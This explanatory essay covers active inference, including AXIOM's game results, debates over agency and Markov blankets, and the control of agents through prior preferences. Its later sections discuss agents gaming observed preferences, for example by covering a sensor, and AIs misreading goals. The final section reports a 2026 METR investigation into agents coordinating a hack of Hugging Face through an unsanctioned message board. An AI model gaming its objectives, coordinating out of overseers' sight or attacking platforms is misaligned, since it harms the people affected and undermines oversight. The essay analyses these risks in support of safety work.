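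Each model adds a new component when the existing ones explain an observation badly. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries merging components of the fourth model, which lets it generalize. For example, if it has lost points several times when a ball hit different parts of the bottom of the screen, it can merge these events into one rule about the whole bottom edge. AXIOM plans by simulating sequences of actions and scoring them by expected reward and information gain.

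Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data: BBF, which learns without a model of the game, and DreamerV3, which learns one. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. These are the average total rewards over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
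| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, some by a huge margin, and tied with the better one in two. Its averages in Cross and Drive were lower than either rival's, although Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as both in every game.

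The last column complicates the case for curiosity. Without the information gain term, AXIOM's average was higher in eight of the ten games. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are larger, and removing the term turned AXIOM's two defeats there into wins. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity drew the agent toward informative situations in which it lost points. Curiosity did help the agent find rewards sooner in Bounce, and 10,000 steps may also be too few for exploration to improve the score.

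AXIOM's success therefore owes more to its model of the world than to expected free energy. Heins and colleagues built in the assumptions that a scene consists of objects, that objects move in simple ways and that they interact only occasionally. They also designed the games, whose single-colored shapes fit these assumptions well. They acknowledge that they engineered this knowledge and that AXIOM would need to learn it from data before it could play Atari games or Minecraft. Giving a reinforcement learning agent the same object model would show how much active inference contributes.

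The results on computing power are mixed. AXIOM has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan, while BBF does no planning. With planning included, AXIOM is about two to four times faster than DreamerV3 and two to four times slower than BBF.

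### The comparison with deep learning in 2006

In 2024 Namjoshi said active inference was about where deep learning had been in 2006. Most early active inference models simulated simple behavioral experiments, so they did not need to handle complex environments.

Scale is the main obstacle. An agent with four possible actions has 256 plans of four steps, but more than a trillion plans of 20 steps. In 2026 Nuijten and colleagues made some progress by replacing the list of whole plans with a calculation that grows in proportion to the number of steps. They tried it on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent sees only the squares around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The standard active inference methods could not run on DoorKey because they have to list every state and observation. The new agent succeeded in 89 of 100 runs, as did a version without the epistemic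 priors, which took slightly fewer steps.

This is progress from tiny problems to small ones. Deep learning's breakthrough came in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. On Namjoshi's timetable, active inference would reach the same point around 2030, so the lack of a breakthrough by late 2026 doesn't refute the comparison. But the comparison is a weak forecast, because plenty of methods looked promising in 2006 and never took off. The ImageNet win was persuasive partly because the winners had not designed the contest. Active inference researchers built both JAXbounce and AXIOM's ten games, so a clear win on a benchmark from outside the field would be much stronger evidence.

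## Agency, goals and oversight of AI

An agent can use expected free energy to choose between plans, but expected free energy doesn't determine which things count as agents or what an artificial agent should prefer. Namjoshi discusses both questions, along with risk and regulation, in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview.

### Agency as a matter of degree

The interviewer, Tim Scarfe, asked whether the systems that active inference describes really are agents or only behave as if they were. Namjoshi answered that agency is a useful description and comes in degrees. Anything that can alter or control its surroundings has some agency. Something that also anticipates and plans has a more complex form of agency, and people have many more layers of it.

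Namjoshi's simplest case is a loop of four chemicals that repairs the wall around it. Namjoshi first says the loop has no agency in the ordinary sense, because the chemicals merely react. But a modeller could describe the loop as a control system that keeps its wall intact, and Namjoshi would then call it an agent, though a very uninteresting one. The modeller chooses whether to use this description based on whether it helps predict what the loop will do. Namjoshi doesn't claim to know what the loop is in itself.

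Jeff Beck, who also works on Bayesian models of agents, takes a similar view in Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models* (2026) and suggests a way to apply it. If you can see only what a system does, you could model it as a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions, or as a planner that simulates possible futures and picks the best. If the rule needs a huge number of parameters and the planner needs only 40, Beck would choose the planner and call the system an agent. You would still have to look inside to be sure, because a rule and a planner can behave identically. This is easy for some artificial agents, such as AXIOM, whose designers wrote its planner.

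Scarfe's own standard is stricter, requiring an agent to have real intentions and to cause its own actions. In 2024 Scarfe thought AI had no agency in this sense, and gave this as the main reason for doubting that AI threatened humanity's survival.

This standard is closer to everyday usage, since nobody thinks a thermostat decides to turn on the heating. There is also a scholarly case against treating living things as elaborate control systems. According to New Books Network, Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the tradition behind the free energy principle, which analyzes guided missiles and animals in the same terms, cannot adequately explain living organisms.

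But in the later conversation with Beck, Scarfe suggested that no agent can literally cause its own actions. Self-causation is also a poor guide to danger, because a system can do damage without intending anything. Namjoshi's scale doesn't measure danger either, since a simple controller in a power station could do much more harm than a sophisticated planner that only plays video games.

### Where an agent ends

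To describe something as an agent, a modeller has to decide where it ends and its environment begins. Active inference uses Markov blankets to mark this boundary. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers often mistake these features of their models for features of the world.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a statistical tool. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once you know them, leaves nothing more to learn about it from any variable outside the set. For example, a burglar or a cat might set off a motion alarm. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was the cat tells you nothing more about whether the alarm went off.

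Friston's 2013 paper, which drew Namjoshi into the field, gave blankets a larger role. Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that settled into a blob, labelled the eight most closely connected particles as the inside, and worked out their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this result depended on the modeller's choices. Friston counted electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the Newtonian forces in the simulation, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a very different network. They compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help describe a mountain but are not part of it.

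Blankets can also put the boundary in odd places. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the tap activates nerve cells in the spine that make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same cells. By definition, a variable's blanket includes the other causes of its effects, so the hammer belongs to the blanket of the brain's command.

Namjoshi mostly escapes this objection because he treats agency as a description. Bruineberg and colleagues find that position less problematic than the alternatives but also less interesting, and it can't establish where an agent's real boundary lies. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between using blankets as a tool and taking them to be real. Namjoshi seems to be somewhere on that continuum. He argues that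 people could not get around in the world unless their models had some connection to reality. That is plausible, but several models of the same system can have such a connection and still differ on where the system's boundary lies.

### Agency and the law

Namjoshi thinks definitions of agency will matter most in law. Some people online already argue that chatbots are persons and that companies are enslaving them. Namjoshi calls this a fringe view but worries that, without good definitions, we might treat a system as being like us when it isn't, or fail to notice one that is. Namjoshi hopes mathematics will help, because an equation is less vague than a word like "agency" and carries fewer value judgments.

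Beck suggests measuring how sophisticated an agent is with something like transfer entropy. This would measure how much better you can predict a system's next action from its past inputs and actions than from its past actions alone. An equation would at least make disagreements clearer, because two people who disagree about whether a robot is an agent could still agree on that number.

Beck dislikes thresholds and would rather speak of degrees, but the law often needs a threshold, and a court would not know what to do with a measurement alone. Police can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood very precisely, but legislators still had to set a legal limit.

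The equation might also measure the wrong thing. Whether it is wrong to mistreat a system probably depends on whether it can suffer, and whether it is responsible for its actions depends partly on what it understands. Control over its surroundings doesn't show that a system can suffer or that it understands what it is doing. A precise definition can also have a misleading name. In 2023 Friston and colleagues mathematically defined what they called reactive, sentient and intentional behavior. Their definition of "sentient" behavior only requires planning with a model of what actions will lead to, so a small program in a grid world can qualify. A judge who remembered the word but not the equation could easily make the first of Namjoshi's two mistakes.

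Namjoshi's legal worry is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that agency is just a useful description. We can fail to notice that a system is like us only if there is a fact about whether it is, and a definition of agency chosen because it helps with prediction may not capture that fact.

### Preferences as a means of control

Scarfe asked how people could make an active inference agent do what they want if it keeps learning and adapting. Namjoshi replied that designers keep a good deal of control. They can set the agent's prior preferences, build in human knowledge, and make some plans so improbable that the agent would hardly ever choose them, while leaving it free to choose among the rest.

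Namjoshi compares this to how people develop. Evolution shapes what a newborn expects, and parents and culture narrow those expectations further. Namjoshi tells a story about a cousin's toddler in Switzerland who met a playmate and exchanged a tentative kiss on the cheek, because both children had watched their parents do it. They could physically have done something else, but they had learned that this was expected.

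Whether a low probability is a good safeguard depends on the numbers. Suppose a designer gives collisions a probability of one in a million in the agent's prior preferences. A plan certain to cause a collision then carries a penalty of 13.8 nats, but a plan with a 1% chance of one carries a penalty of only 0.138. In the last section, finding out whether it was raining was worth up to 0.693 nats. If looking had no other drawback, the agent would accept a collision risk of up to 5% to find out.

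Lowering the preferred probability of a collision helps only slowly, since each tenfold reduction adds 2.3 nats to the penalty. Setting it to zero gives an infinitely bad score to any plan with even the slightest chance of a collision. If every plan has some chance of one, including standing still, the agent cannot choose between them.

The designer could assign the low probability to the plan instead. But an agent that makes ten random choices a second makes 864,000 a day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the forbidden plan, the agent has a 58% chance of choosing it at least once that day. The designer can avoid this by having the agent always take the most probable plan, or by removing the forbidden plan. Even then, the agent may reach the same result by a route the designer didn't think of. It may also wrongly expect a dangerous plan to be safe because its model of the world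 is poor.

Scarfe also cited the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and worried that imposing goals might destroy the flexibility that made the agent worth having. Namjoshi answered that no agent can explore every possible plan anyway, so it loses little if designers rule out the irrelevant ones.

Some evidence supports Scarfe's view. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four agents navigating a small grid world. The agents differed in how strongly they preferred the goal and in whether they also had intermediate goals. In this small test, intermediate goals gave the best performance overall, but the agents that had them learned less about how their actions changed the environment. Torresan and colleagues also say that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences,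 which is a serious gap if preferences are the main means of control.

The saying has a more troubling implication that Namjoshi doesn't address. An agent's preferences are often about what it observes, which is only a sign of what the designer wants. An agent that prefers a dry reading could get one by covering its sensor. Torresan and colleagues note that when researchers try active inference agents on reinforcement learning tasks, they commonly make the reward the preferred observation. A badly chosen reward would then cause the same trouble as in reinforcement learning.

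Beck proposes a more cautious way to set goals, because an AI told to end world hunger might do so by killing everyone. Beck would estimate the outcomes that human decisions currently produce, have the AI aim for those, and then change the target slightly and evaluate the consequences. This should avoid the most extreme misinterpretations of a goal. But someone still has to measure all the outcomes that matter, and small changes only help if the harm from one becomes visible before the next.

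### Agents that learn their own preferences

In all of these methods, people write the preferences. Namjoshi expects the field to move toward agents that learn the structure of their world and their own goals, and considers how they will behave an open question. They may try to survive, as living things do, but could also do very strange things. Namjoshi mentions Noor Sajid's research on agents with learned preferences.

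In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) tested a method they call Pepper. The agent first learns a model of its environment by acting at random. It then acts for short episodes without reward, and after each one it adds what it encountered to a running count. The more often the agent has encountered something, the more it prefers that thing.

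In one test, the agent moved around a grid representing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. When the map stayed the same, the agent settled in a small area. It explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When the map changed at every step, the agent went back to satisfying its preferences and headed straight for one of two places, whatever the map looked like.

The other test took place in a three-dimensional room with colored floor tiles and grey walls. The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to one stayed there. In an earlier paper, *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid and others used a smaller frozen lake with a Frisbee to fetch. Agents that learned their preferences could come to seek either the Frisbee or the holes.

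This is another form of the famine problem discussed earlier. An agent that learns to prefer whatever usually happens will be satisfied with it, whether it is good or bad. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that designers who give up rewards lose their only clear way of telling the agent what to do. They say that Pepper would be unsuitable for autonomous vehicles unless someone supervised its preferences. Autonomous vehicles are one of the uses Namjoshi hopes to see for active inference.

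Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, explains the underlying difficulty in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. By default, an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. It has no built-in drive to do anything useful. The usual solution is a "fixed prior", an expectation that experience cannot change. For example, people who are getting cold can't revise the body temperature they expect, so they have to warm up.

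Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed only fairly simple things, such as body temperature and the need for food, because DNA could not specify something as detailed as a career. People learn the rest. If you have learned that you usually wear a jacket in cold weather, you expect to be wearing one when you go out in the cold, and that expectation works as a goal.

Kulveit's account supports Namjoshi's comparison with evolution and upbringing but makes it less reassuring. People start with much the same fixed priors and end up wanting very different things. Kulveit notes, for example, that children who grow up somewhere violent or unstable learn different expectations about risk. A designer who fixed a few preferences and left the rest to learning should expect similar variety in what the resulting systems want.

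Designers could have more influence by choosing what the agent learns from. When asked how to build an agent that behaves well in Italy, Namjoshi said he would teach it the way Italians teach their children, through imitation and feedback. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes related research in which an agent learns its preferences from simulated expert behavior. An agent taught by example will still have to guess what to do in situations the examples don't cover.

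### People, companies and regulation

Namjoshi expects companies to build systems with more agency, perhaps starting in manufacturing and autonomous vehicles, and doubts that anything will stop them. But in October 2024 Namjoshi was less worried about the nightmare scenarios of science fiction than about people connecting AI to critical systems, or letting it make decisions that should involve a human, before the law had caught up. People who would misuse the technology could also get hold of it. Beck is likewise more concerned about malicious people than malicious AI, partly because people still specify the goals of AI systems. That reason does not apply to agents that learn their own goals.

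Namjoshi supports some safeguards, but not so many that they stop research, and leaves it to others to decide where that limit is. Namjoshi doubts that companies will regulate themselves well enough, because their incentives do not favor caution and some of their ethics committees may be just for show. When Scarfe asked about social media, Namjoshi said that some regulation would have been useful, but that even well-meant rules might have had terrible effects that nobody foresaw. Namjoshi would like AI to help predict the effects of policies before governments adopt them, but concedes that this is unrealistic for now because it would take so much data.

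Namjoshi is also skeptical that markets will solve the problem. Scarfe described a proposal by the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos for a kind of direct democracy in which everyone's personal AI acts on their behalf, much as automated traders do in financial markets. Namjoshi thought this relied too much on the invisible hand, and pointed out that an economy can do well while many people in it feel they are not doing well.

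According to Scarfe, some enthusiasts for the free energy principle trust self-organization to produce good outcomes if people build decentralized systems and leave them alone. Namjoshi replied that evolution took a billion years and a great many organisms died in the process, and that many civilizations have died out. The principle gives no grounds for this optimism, because it describes whatever persists, and a dictatorship can persist as well as a democracy can.

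Namjoshi doesn't appear to have said anything more recent in public about risk. The interview questions in the 2026 *Questions Notes* are about mathematics and theory, not regulation.

Namjoshi's most specific fear in 2024 was that some kind of event might have to happen before people learned to regulate these systems properly. Such an event happened in 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Because the agents coordinated the attack among themselves, Namjoshi's contrast between dangerous people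 and rogue machines now looks too simple. It is not yet clear whether better regulation will follow.
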